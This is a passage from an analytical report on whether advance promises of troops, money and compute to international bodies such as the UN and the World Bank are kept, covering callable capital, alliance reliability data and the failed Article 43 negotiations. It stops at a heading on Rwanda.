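# Resources promised in advance to international institutions: whether standing commitments hold, and what this means for compute reserves

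## What a standing commitment is and when it counts as kept

A standing commitment is an advance promise to supply a resource to an international body when it is needed. Governments have promised soldiers, money, oil stocks and vaccine doses in this way, and several recent proposals would add computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). The obligations these promises create vary widely.

A government can list an infantry battalion in the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, the United Nations' register of units that states might send on peacekeeping missions. According to the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on the register, UN headquarters assumes that the government has approved a listed unit in principle. The government still decides whether to send the unit once the invitation comes, and it can delete the entry at any time. A government can also pay money into the Central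 Emergency Response Fund, which the UN General Assembly established in 2005 and which, as Humanitarian Action's *Glossary* explains, lets UN teams in a stricken country start relief work immediately. Unlike with the battalion, the UN does not need the government's further approval to use this money in a crisis.

### Who holds, who calls, who has paid

Promises differ in who holds the resource until it is needed, who makes the call (the decision to deliver the promised resource), and who has already paid. Based on these differences, promises fall into eight forms, ordered roughly from loosest to firmest.

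| Form | What it amounts to | Who holds the resource | Who makes the call | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to agree later | The parties undertake to negotiate a supply arrangement at some point | The state | Nobody, until a further agreement names someone | Nobody |
| Standby pledge | A state lists a resource as available and may still refuse | The state | The state, after a request | The state, for upkeep |
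| Rota | States take turns to keep a resource ready for a fixed period | The state on duty | Usually the member states together, by consensus | The state on duty, for its turn |
| Voluntary pledge | A government announces a sum with no legal duty to pay it | The state | The state | Nobody, until the transfer |
| Assessed contribution | Members owe a sum by treaty under an agreed scale | The state, until it pays | The institution, when its members vote the budget | Each member that has sent its share |
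| Callable obligation | The resource stays with the state, which must by law supply it after a valid call | The state | The institution, under its voting rules | The state, if it has set the resource aside |
| Contracted share of private output | A company agrees to supply a fixed part of what it makes | The company | The buyer, on the contract's terms | The buyer, in whole or in part |
| Institution-owned asset | The institution has bought the resource or commands it directly | The institution | The institution | Members or donors, in advance |

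The table does not include case-by-case loans, in which a government that has promised nothing beforehand decides to lend a resource for one operation. A standby pledge can come close to this in practice, because the government still decides at the time whether to provide the resource.

Whoever holds a resource has to keep it in working order, and can also use it for something else. A United Nations policy on operational readiness describes the job of generating and preparing military units as "solely national". The UN can only check the units. A unit enters the register at the lowest of four levels based on paperwork. It moves up after a successful visit by a UN team, and again once its government has supplied equipment lists, cargo lists and the time needed to deploy. For the top level, the government must also declare that the unit can deploy within 60 days without restrictions, and sign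 an agreement to that effect. The UN learns a good deal about the unit's condition this way, but the government still controls the unit.

The call works differently in a callable obligation. At the World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), member governments owe capital that they have never paid over. According to the World Bank's *IBRD Callable Capital* (2024), the bank's executive directors can demand it by a majority of the total voting power. A government still owes its share if its director votes against the demand. The state keeps the resource under both arrangements, so possession alone is weak evidence of how firm a promise is.

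### Four tests of whether a promise held

A promise can hold in one respect and fail in another, so this report tests four things separately: whether the giver made the promise binding, whether it funded the promise, whether the resource arrived on time, and whether it arrived when delivery required a sacrifice from the giver.

The binding test is about legal form. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, a glossary for pooled funds that the bank looks after as trustee, defines a pledge as only a donor's "expression of interest". A legal duty begins with a contribution agreement, which fixes the currency, the amount and the payment dates. A "qualified" contribution falls between the two because it still depends on final approval by the donor's own authorities, in some cases its legislature. The word "commitment" does not reliably show whether a donor is legally bound, because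 institutions define it differently. The UN's MPTF Office administers many joint funds, and its *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms* defines a commitment as a sum for which a donor has signed, whether or not it has paid. The World Bank glossary defines it as a liability that arises when a fund approves spending. Adding up "commitments" across the two would therefore mix money owed to funds with money that funds owe.

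A binding promise can still lack money behind it. A commitment passes the funding test if a legislature has voted the sum, or if the promised battalion has its vehicles and trained soldiers. Even when a fund records a contribution as paid, the cash may still be in the donor's treasury. The World Bank, for example, treats a contribution as paid when the donor hands over cash or a promissory note (a written promise to pay on demand), and it separately tracks the notes it has not yet turned into cash.

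The timing test requires a due date. Contribution agreements have one, so the World Bank can list sums as "past due". For units at the top readiness level, the United Nations' *Guidelines on the Rapid Deployment Level of the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System* give the government 60 days from the UN's formal request to assemble the unit and have it fully prepared to leave from the agreed port, not counting the journey. A government that promises help "in the coming years" has set no date, so the timing test gives no result.

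The cost test is the hardest to apply and probably the most informative. The test is whether the giver delivered the resource despite a strong reason to keep it, as when a government sends soldiers it also needs at home. The reasoning comes from a dispute among political scientists about treaties. Some had observed that states mostly comply with international agreements, with little enforcement, and drew hopeful conclusions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require modest changes. They proposed measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

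In their worked example, two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to cut it. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5 per cent, each side need only threaten two periods of retaliation. Even if both threaten to retaliate for ever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and tariff cuts differ from commitments of troops or money. But the same logic applies to those commitments, so a long record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of what states will do when a promise becomes demanding.

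Nobody can observe what a state would have done without its promise. Downs and colleagues use the situation at signing or the trend before signing as a proxy, and admit that both are crude. For a promised resource, one can at least look at what the giver supplied in earlier years and what else it needed the resource for when the institution asked for it.

### The delivery rate and how it misleads

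The usual single figure for a record of promises is the delivery rate:

delivery rate = amount that arrived by the due date ÷ amount promised for that date

Suppose ten governments promise an emergency fund $200 million by 30 June. They deliver $120 million by that date and another $40 million in November, but never deliver the last $40 million. The delivery rate counts only money that arrives on time, so it is 120 ÷ 200, or 60 per cent. An official who ignored the due date and counted all the money received by December would report 80 per cent.

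Even a correctly calculated delivery rate can make a government that promises little look good. Suppose one government has been giving the fund $18 million a year, promises $20 million and pays it all. A second has been giving $10 million, promises $60 million and pays $45 million. Their delivery rates are 100 and 75 percent, but the second has added $35 million to its usual contribution and the first has added $2 million. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with school orchestras. In their example, a school board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

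The share of a commitment that was kept cannot be calculated if nobody has called it. A sum belongs in the denominator only once a call has made it due, so the share for an uncalled promise is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. It is then accurate to say either "no government has ever defaulted" or "no government has ever delivered", though the two statements suggest opposite conclusions.

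A government can also announce the same money twice. For example, it might promise a fund $20 million in January, then announce $30 million at a conference in September, of which only $10 million is new. If it pays the $30 million on time, an analyst who scores each announcement separately will record $50 million promised and $50 million delivered, although the fund received only $30 million.

### A reserve that nobody has called

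Callable capital, the money that governments owe to the World Bank and similar lenders on demand, is a somewhat difficult case for the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* gives IBRD's total capital as $332 billion, of which members have paid in $24 billion and the other $308 billion is callable. IBRD may call this money only to meet its bond and guarantee obligations. It has never done so in some eighty years, and neither has any other major multilateral development bank (MDB), according to Humphrey's study of the banks' treaties, *The legal underpinnings of MDB callable capital* (2024).

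The obligation clearly passes the binding test, because it rests on a treaty that each member has ratified. Its funding is less certain. When the World Bank surveyed its members, the 26 that replied held 69 per cent of the shares. From the survey, the bank calculated that governments could pay at least $65 billion of the $296 billion then callable, or roughly 22 per cent, without a further vote in parliament. Even that figure is somewhat generous, because about $48 billion of it would come from Japan, Germany and France, whose governments can skip the vote only if the payment fits within existing budgets.

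There is no record of how long governments take to pay, only the estimates they gave the bank, which range from a few days to a year. The cost test also has no result, and a call would probably come at a very bad moment. One of the bank's own examples of what might lead to a call is a simultaneous default by its three largest borrowers.

Members of the expert panel that reviewed these banks' capital for the G20 group of large economies argue, in the Center for Global Development's *Making the Best Use of MDBs’ $2 Trillion in Callable Capital*, that the lack of past calls does not matter. They say that insurance keeps its value in years without a fire, and that the lack of calls is evidence that calls are very unlikely, not that governments would refuse one. They concede that national budget procedures leave real uncertainty about how a call would work. Scope Ratings, a credit rating agency,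 gives that uncertainty more weight. It describes callable capital as "untested" and observes that few international rules or sanctions oblige a state to comply. Scope (2023) adds that when past strains threatened the banks' top credit ratings, shareholders agreed to ordinary capital increases as a precaution. Those increases show goodwill towards the banks, but they are not evidence of how a call would go.

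The panel members are right that the promise has been useful. Humphrey recounts that New York investors distrusted the new bank in the 1940s, and that a 1946 ruling by the US Attorney General, confirming that the United States was liable for its share, helped make the first bond issue possible a year later. S&P Global Ratings (2026) still counts callable capital among IBRD's strengths. But this usefulness doesn't show that the promise would hold if called. A guarantee can reassure lenders without ever being paid out, whereas a battalion is of little use to a peacekeeping mission until it arrives. The fair entry for callable capital is therefore "binding, partly funded, otherwise unproven", and that may never change, since the banks manage their finances to avoid having to make a call.

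### Compute and compute reserves

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute reserve is compute that someone sets aside or contracts for in advance so that an institution can use it on call. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, use the phrase "public AI compute reserve" more loosely, for schemes that give researchers and start-ups access to chips they could not afford. NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is closer to the stricter sense. It is a US federal blueprint for computing capacity that the government could call on in a national crisis. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) likens the reserve's role to that of the US Merchant Marine, the civilian fleet that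 carries military cargo in wartime. An international reserve would have to draw on a resource that very few countries hold. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, as reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). That computing power is also already in use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company whose customers, capability research and safety research compete for the same chips, so more for one means less for another. A company that held chips back for an international body would face the same kind of loss, which would be greatest when demand for chips was high.

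## Why states promise in advance and why they keep the last word

Governments often promise to supply something in a crisis but reserve the right to decide again when the crisis comes. They may have good reasons for both choices, even though making both can look like bad faith. A standing commitment has to hold despite the tension between them.

### The case for promising early

The most familiar argument for promising in advance is speed. An epidemic or an invasion can spread within days, while negotiating who will send what, under whose command and at whose expense, can take months. Governments that have already settled these terms only have to decide whether to go ahead.

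A government also gains by waiting for others to pay, as Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explain in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). When one ally pays for forces that deter a common enemy, all the allies are safer, including those that paid nothing. Each ally counts only its own benefit when it decides how much to spend, so together they spend too little, and the largest ally pays a disproportionate share. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 the bigger economies in NATO tended to spend a larger part of their national income on defence.

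An invented example shows how large the shortfall can be. Ten identical states draw on a shared emergency pool. Each unit costs its giver 1 to supply, and the value to each state of one more unit is 1,000 divided by the number of units already in the pool. A state that considers only its own benefit stops giving once the pool holds 1,000 units, or 100 from each state if they contribute equally, because another unit would cost the state more than it gained. But each unit benefits all ten states, so adding more is worthwhile for the group until the pool holds 10,000 units, or 1,000 from each. With the larger pool, each state spends 900 more and receives about 2,303 in added value (1,000 times the natural logarithm of 10). All ten therefore have reason to sign a deal in which each promises 1,000 units on condition that the others do the same.

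A publicly known reserve may also help before anyone uses it, by deterring an attacker or reassuring a possible victim. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study of alliances and disputes between 1816 and 2000. States whose alliances required a lot of peacetime military coordination were 23 per cent less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than states whose alliances required little. The coordination may not have caused the difference, since governments that agree to train together may already be closer friends. Reassurance also has limits. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, points out that Poland still raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked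 to host US nuclear weapons.

Finally, planners need to know which forces they will have. A staff officer can book ships for a named battalion and check that its radios work with its neighbours' radios, but can do neither for a unit that a government might offer later. The 23 per cent figure is more relevant to this argument than to the promise alone, because it compares alliances by how much joint preparation they require.

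### What changes between the promise and the call

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when making it is the best choice today but keeping it will no longer be the best choice when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the standard account and uses a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice, and the government pays. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

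Promises of emergency help have a similar problem. Before a crisis, a government benefits from its promise partly because the promise helps deter an attack. Once an attack happens, that benefit is gone, and the government faces immediate spending or casualties that were only a distant possibility when it signed.

A simple rule describes the decision on the day. A state delivers if

B + P > C

where B is the benefit to that state of delivering its own share, P is the penalty it would suffer for refusing, and C is what delivery costs it on the day.

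In the example of the shared pool, suppose that nine states have delivered and the tenth is deciding. Its 1,000 units would raise the pool from 9,000 to 10,000, which is worth about 105 to it, but it would give up 1,000 by delivering. It will refuse unless the penalty exceeds about 895, even though it was right to sign and would still prefer the whole deal to no deal. The other nine face the same calculation. Signing together solves under-provision only if something makes refusing worse for each state than delivering.

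Governments that want to be believed can act beforehand to raise P or to signal that B is high. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two methods, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating "audience costs", the political punishment that people at home will impose if the leader backs down. This raises P. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. The money is gone whatever the government later decides, so spending it does not by itself change the decision, but it suggests to others that B is high, because a government that cared little would not have spent it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

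Real preparations rarely fit only one category. A government that buys transport aircraft and trains a battalion for the cold has sunk a cost and also lowered C, because the battalion is now cheaper to send. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later bring down. The yearly upkeep of a standby unit is probably closest to an instalment cost. In Quek's experiments, all four types made signals more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

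The idea of deliberately tying one's hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who offered it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its new worldwide security commitments believable (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). It depends on P, the penalty for breaking a promise, being large, and researchers disagree about how large it is. Some expect a real penalty. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, for example, argues that governments check potential allies' records before choosing one, so a state that breaks its word should find partners harder to get. Yet states do sign alliances with unreliable partners, which *International reputation and alliance portfolios* tries to explain.

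In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry doubts that the United States would automatically damage its other alliances by failing to defend one ally. The other allies may even welcome the refusal if they fear a wider war more than American desertion. The same could happen in a pool of money or equipment, because members who would like to keep their own share have little reason to punish the first one that does.

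### Why governments keep the last word

A government could raise P by signing a stricter promise. Many choose not to, and an obvious reason is that their soldiers may be killed or may kill the wrong people. In September 2009, a German officer in Afghanistan called in an air strike near Kunduz that killed many civilians, and the German government faced criticism at home and abroad. A government that will have to answer for such an outcome wants to judge the mission before it sends anyone.

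Many governments also need their legislature's consent, and they write treaties to allow for this. Almost all the bilateral defence treaties of the United States require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, points out that this wording does not specify how the parties must act, on what scale or how soon. Japan faces tighter constitutional limits. Air University's *Testing Reliability of Allies and Partners* summarises a model by the analyst Fryer, in which Japan joins a collective operation only when there is a clear request from outside, agreement among political leaders, legal and institutional readiness, and a story that the public will accept. Fryer finds all four conditions during the Iraq War. On this account, Japan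 can be a dependable partner, but an ally could not tell from a treaty alone whether to expect help.

A promised resource usually has other uses, which worries the allies of a great power. ISSF's *Article Review 112 on “Divided Priorities”* discusses research, based on the Vietnam War, into how allies such as West Germany respond when their protector fights elsewhere. According to that research, they often oppose such wars because they fear the protector will end up broke and unable or unwilling to keep its main commitments. If the war lasts long enough, they look for other ways to protect themselves. A promise can therefore lose value because the giver is occupied elsewhere, even if it never refuses to help.

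A government that lets another body decide must also trust that body's judgement. Scholars of alliances describe two opposite fears: abandonment, when an ally fails to come, and entrapment, when an ally drags a state into a war it did not want. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* examines how states try to limit both through how precisely they write the treaty and how far they integrate their forces. For example, the treaty of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a Cold War alliance, precisely limited the American obligation to cases of communist aggression. Storm explains that the United States therefore owed Pakistan nothing under that treaty when India attacked Pakistan in 1971, although a separate agreement between the United States and Pakistan did apply. Governments can also protect themselves through the voting rule, as in the European Union's battlegroups, which cannot deploy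 until every member government agrees.

Finally, deciding case by case gives a government bargaining power. Before agreeing to help, it can ask for a say over command, a narrower mission or payment of its costs. Uncertainty can also restrain both friends and enemies. In the 1950s, the United States deliberately left it unclear when it would fight over Taiwan. Storm describes the aim as discouraging aggression from both sides of the strait, since a guaranteed defence might have encouraged the government in Taipei to provoke a war.

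Some of these reasons are weaker for resources other than troops, because lending money or computing power puts no soldiers in danger. But legislatures still guard budgets, the resource has other uses, and the lender gives up bargaining power if it promises unconditionally.

### Ten promises and one shared shock

An institution that depends on several givers needs to know how likely each one is to deliver and whether they are likely to refuse together.

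Suppose again that ten states each promise 1,000 units, and that each delivers its full share with probability 0.8. On average, 8,000 units arrive. If the states decide independently, the number that deliver follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that at least half the promised units arrive is 99.4 per cent. If a single shock determines whether all of the states deliver or none do, that chance falls to 80 per cent.

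| Amount the institution needs | Chance if refusals are independent | Chance if one shock decides for all |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 5,000 units | 99.4% | 80% |
| At least 8,000 units | 67.8% | 80% |
| All 10,000 units | 10.7% | 80% |

Shared refusals are worse than independent ones for an institution that has collected twice as many promises as it needs, but better for one that needs every unit promised. Extra promises protect an institution against independent refusals but not against a shared shock. If the same shock would make every state refuse, a hundred promises have the same 80 per cent chance of being kept as one.

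Even a modest chance of a shared shock matters. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of stopping every state from delivering, and that otherwise each state decides independently and delivers with probability 8/9. Each state's overall chance of delivering is still 0.8, but the chance that at least half the units arrive is now about 90 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from that event.

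The delivery rule suggests when refusals will cluster. A pandemic raises C for every country that might give away vaccines, and a financial panic does the same for every treasury. Refusals can also cluster because a mission looks dangerous and matters little to any of the givers, as in 1994, when governments with troops on the UN's standby list declined to send them to Rwanda. Delivery rates from small, separate emergencies in the past would show little of this risk.

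### Whether a promise changes what a state does

Downs and colleagues object that states mostly sign agreements to do what they were already willing to do. Their objection has led political scientists to argue in detail about one treaty, the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the IMF's approval. Members choose when to accept it, so researchers can compare governments that have accepted with those that have not.

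Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied which governments accepted the Article VIII obligation and which then complied. She found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them to some extent. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same case and questioned that conclusion, because governments that accept Article VIII may already differ from those that do not in ways that researchers cannot directly observe. When she used a statistical method that tried to allow for such differences, the commitment itself appeared to have little constraining power.

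To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that nine in ten signatories keep payments free but only four in ten non-signatories do, a gap of 50 percentage points. If eight in ten signatories would have kept payments free without signing, then signing changed the behaviour of only one in ten, and the remaining 40 points reflect who chose to sign. But nobody can observe what signatories would have done without signing.

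Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias is a problem but rejected von Stein's conclusions. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect on behaviour. They also argued that her method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and that selection explained little of the difference between her estimate and the original one.

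The reply's logic is right, but the size of the effect remains in doubt because estimates of it depend heavily on the method. Screening is still useful to someone planning a reserve, because a list of signatories that would have helped anyway shows whom to ask. But a reluctant government that is persuaded to sign cannot be expected to deliver at the same rate. Article VIII is also less demanding than most standing commitments. It requires a government to refrain routinely from restrictions, whereas a standing commitment may require it to hand something over during an emergency.

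### How often allies fight as promised

Military alliances are a harder test, and researchers have counted them more carefully than any other standing commitment. Estimates of how often they hold range from 14 to 75 per cent. Storm reports two early counts, both from the 1980s, that simply measured how often states joined their allies' wars. Sabrosky found that they did so in 27 per cent of cases, and Siverson and King found 23 per cent.

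Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of those treaties had not required anyone to fight. Some applied only against a named enemy or in a particular region, and others promised only neutrality or consultation. When Leeds and colleagues compared what each state did with what it had promised, the share of alliances that held rose to 74.5 per cent. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also puts the figure at about 75 per cent.

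*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) then extended the approach of Leeds and colleagues to 2003. According to Storm, it found that states kept 50 per cent of alliance commitments overall and 41.18 per cent of those in defence pacts. For defence pacts after 1945, the figure was 13.95 per cent. Storm gives 59 defence-pact cases up to 1944 and 43 from 1945 onwards, so the percentages imply that allies kept about 36 of the earlier 59 promises (61 per cent) and 6 of the later 43.

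The most recent estimate is more favourable. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, collected updated data, tried several coding rules and concluded that states had fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members.

| Count | Period | Promises included | Share kept |
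|---|---|---|---:|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Alliances whose members went to war, whatever the treaty required | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Defence, offence and non-aggression pacts, where the terms applied | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same approach, over a longer period | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41.2% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14.0% |
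| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war invoked | About 67% |

Much of the spread comes from which promises researchers count. A state keeps a non-aggression pact by not attacking its partner, which is usually easy, while a defence pact requires it to send troops. Counting both kinds together raises the average and makes it a poor guide to whether states keep promises to supply something.

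Whether a promise counts as kept also depends on the definition of help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. Anything less counts as a violation, even if the help was effective. Their dataset therefore records the United States as breaking its promise to Taiwan in 1958. That August, Chinese forces began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands held by the government on Taiwan. The United States sent howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted Taiwanese supply boats, and drew up plans that included nuclear strikes. The missiles helped Taiwan's pilots win air battles, the supply crisis ended, and Taiwan kept the islands.

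Other entries are even less informative. When El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, the United States had defence commitments to both through two regional treaties. The dataset records two violations, although the United States could not have fought for one country without fighting against the other. A newer version of the underlying war data also lists New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War. That change alone would turn one of the 43 later cases from violated to honoured and raise the share honoured from 14 to 16 per cent.

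The cases are also not independent. Researchers count each pairing of an alliance with a war separately, so one war can produce several failures. Six of the 44 entries in Storm's list of cases since 1945 come from the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. The Arab League, a regional body with its own defence pact, appears seven times, each time as a violation. Chiba and colleagues attribute the low post-war figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases. Forty-three cases therefore provide much less information than forty-three independent decisions would. Shared refusals are still dangerous, because an institution that relied on one of these alliances would have gone without help.

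War also tests an unusual selection of alliances. Of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, only 19 per cent were tested under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO does not appear. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the dataset covers only wars between states. Storm suggests that the untested alliances may be the most reliable ones, because enemies believed the promises and did not attack. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler offer a different explanation for a clean record, which is that states in peaceful regions rarely have to honour their alliances and so have few chances to break them. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell from an absence of wars which one is right.

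The defence-pact figures are the closest match for a promise to supply a resource, since keeping such a pact also means giving up something valuable. Judging by them, a planner should not assume that anything like 75 per cent of such promises will be kept. The post-1945 figure of 14 per cent is probably too low as a general forecast, because it rests on few separate decisions and leaves out much of the help that states gave. C is also about as high in war as it gets, so promises of money or equipment may be kept more often, at least when the giver does not face the same emergency.

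## Forces promised to the United Nations

Defence pacts oblige allies to help one another. In 1945, the founders of the United Nations went further by trying to give the Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace, troops on call from every member state. Member states never completed the arrangement, so the UN has had to look for soldiers separately for each mission.

### Article 43 of the UN Charter

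In the first paragraph of Article 43, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council "on its call", but only under "a special agreement or agreements", which did not exist when they signed the Charter. The second paragraph leaves the practical terms to those agreements, including the number and type of troops, their readiness and their general location. Under the third, the Council must start negotiations "as soon as possible", and each state must ratify its agreement through its own constitutional process.

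Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, a member owes troops only after the Security Council has opened talks, the two sides have agreed on a force, and the member has ratified the agreement. Until then, the member has only promised to reach an agreement later, even though the Charter is binding on all members.

The drafters also tried to protect states that might have to send troops without having a seat on the Council. At Canada's suggestion, they added Article 44, which lets such a state take part and vote when the Council decides how to use its forces. A United Nations history of the drafting credits the Dutch representative with the phrase "no military action without representation".

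No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of how UN bodies have applied the provision, describes only one attempt to plan for such agreements, which stalled in July 1947.

### The 1947 negotiations

In February 1946, the Council gave the task to its Military Staff Committee, made up of military chiefs from the five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later, it told the committee to recommend basic principles by 30 April 1947. The committee met the deadline with 41 draft articles and agreed unanimously on 25 of them (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*).

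Under the agreed articles, the permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and other states would add to it later. States that could not provide troops could offer facilities or other help. Each contributor would supply and transport its own units and keep a reserve to replace losses. Only the Council could send the force into action. But the articles contained no troop numbers and left the level of readiness to the later agreements.

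The Soviet Union stood apart from the others on most of the remaining articles.

| Issue | Position of most or all of the other four | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the permanent members' contributions | Comparable overall, but with wide differences in the mix of land, sea and air forces | Equal in overall strength and in composition, unless the Council made an exception |
| Where forces wait | Wherever the contributor has a legal right to keep them | In the contributor's own territory, with an exception for former enemy countries |
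| Bases | A general guarantee of passage and of access to available bases | Assistance and passage under specific agreements, with no mention of bases |
| Withdrawal after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates that the Council would fix | Home within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise |

The dispute over size affected how large a force the Council could get. Suppose one power can spare ten warships and 20,000 soldiers, and another can spare two warships and 60,000 soldiers. Under strict equality, each gives two warships and 20,000 soldiers, so the Council gets four warships and 40,000 soldiers. If the contributions only have to be comparable overall, the first power can give more warships and the second more soldiers, and the Council could get up to twelve warships and 80,000 soldiers.

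The Soviet Union feared that unequal contributions would give its Western rivals an advantage. It also worried that troops at overseas bases would help those rivals encircle it. According to Levin, the United States replied that a rule requiring equal contributions would make it harder to obtain forces from smaller members, which could not match the permanent five.

In June 1947, the Council provisionally adopted most of the agreed articles and turned to the size of contributions. It asked the committee to estimate how large a force the Council would need. The committee replied within five days, but the Council's members still could not agree. The United Nations record shows that the Council then dropped the other disputed articles, including those on bases and withdrawal, without discussing them. In 1961, a member of the British parliament asked about the prospects for agreements under Article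 43. Edward Heath answered for the government that there had been no progress since 1948 and he saw no evidence that the prospects had improved (Hansard, 1961).

### Cold War rivalry and national control

The usual explanation for this failure is the Cold War. Levin broadly accepts it but also cites a different explanation from the historian Jonathan Soffer, that member states did not want to surrender control of their armed forces.

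The 1947 drafts give some support to both. The disputes over size and bases were plainly about which side would gain a military advantage. But even the undisputed articles left governments considerable control. Each contingent would keep a national commander, who could communicate directly with his government "on all matters". China and France wanted to go further by letting a state take back its forces in self-defence or a national emergency, provided it made them available again as soon as possible.

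The other three permanent members did not accept that clause. This counts against Soffer's explanation, because governments that feared losing control should have welcomed a right to take their troops back. The permanent members also had less control to lose than other states, since each could veto any call for troops, including its own. Smaller states had more reason to hesitate, because each would have had one vote on the use of its forces and no veto, but the talks collapsed before the Council could ask them for agreements.

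After the Cold War, in the 1990s, Russia became the keenest of the Security Council's permanent members to put Article 43 into effect. Several other states supported the idea, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali and a UN committee on peacekeeping also favoured negotiations. The United States and the United Kingdom did not publicly support negotiations, and the Council never began them. *Military Component of United Nations Peace-keeping Operations* (Abraszewski, Hennes and colleagues, 1995), a report by the UN's own inspectors, quotes a 1994 American policy paper stating that the United States would neither support a standing UN army nor earmark specific units for UN operations. The United States offered only information about its capabilities, for planning purposes.

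Rivalry therefore explains well why the talks collapsed in 1947, but not why nobody restarted them once the rivalry had eased. By then, governments had a working substitute that let them decide case by case whether to contribute forces, and the most powerful governments preferred it. The law is probably not the obstacle, since Levin concludes that Article 43 is likely still in force and that the Council could open negotiations by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto.

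### Troops raised for each mission

The substitute developed gradually. In November 1950, the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote, recommended that each state keep some trained units that it could quickly make available to the UN "in accordance with its constitutional processes". This was an early standby pledge. In 1956, during the Suez Crisis, the Assembly authorised the first peacekeeping operation. The Security Council has since authorised many more.

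Peacekeepers usually deploy with the consent of the parties to a conflict and do not mount offensives. The Council has instead authorised coalitions of willing states to fight aggressors, as in Korea and Kuwait. Under both arrangements, governments volunteer their troops and negotiate the terms again for every mission. They also don't get the vote that Article 44 would have given them. Levin points out that in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors of peacekeepers had a seat on the Council. But they could decline to send anyone, which protected them more than a vote would have.

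By the second half of 1993, the UN had about 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, and its small headquarters staff could not keep up. Boutros-Ghali had already proposed standby arrangements, under which a government would tell the UN in advance which units it could offer and how quickly. The units would stay at home and train to UN guidelines until the UN asked for them. To let small countries take part, the UN divided its needs into building blocks of different sizes. In a statement on 3 May 1994, four weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the UN Security Council (1994) welcomed the commitments some states had made and encouraged others to join "in so far as possible".

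### Rwanda in 1994

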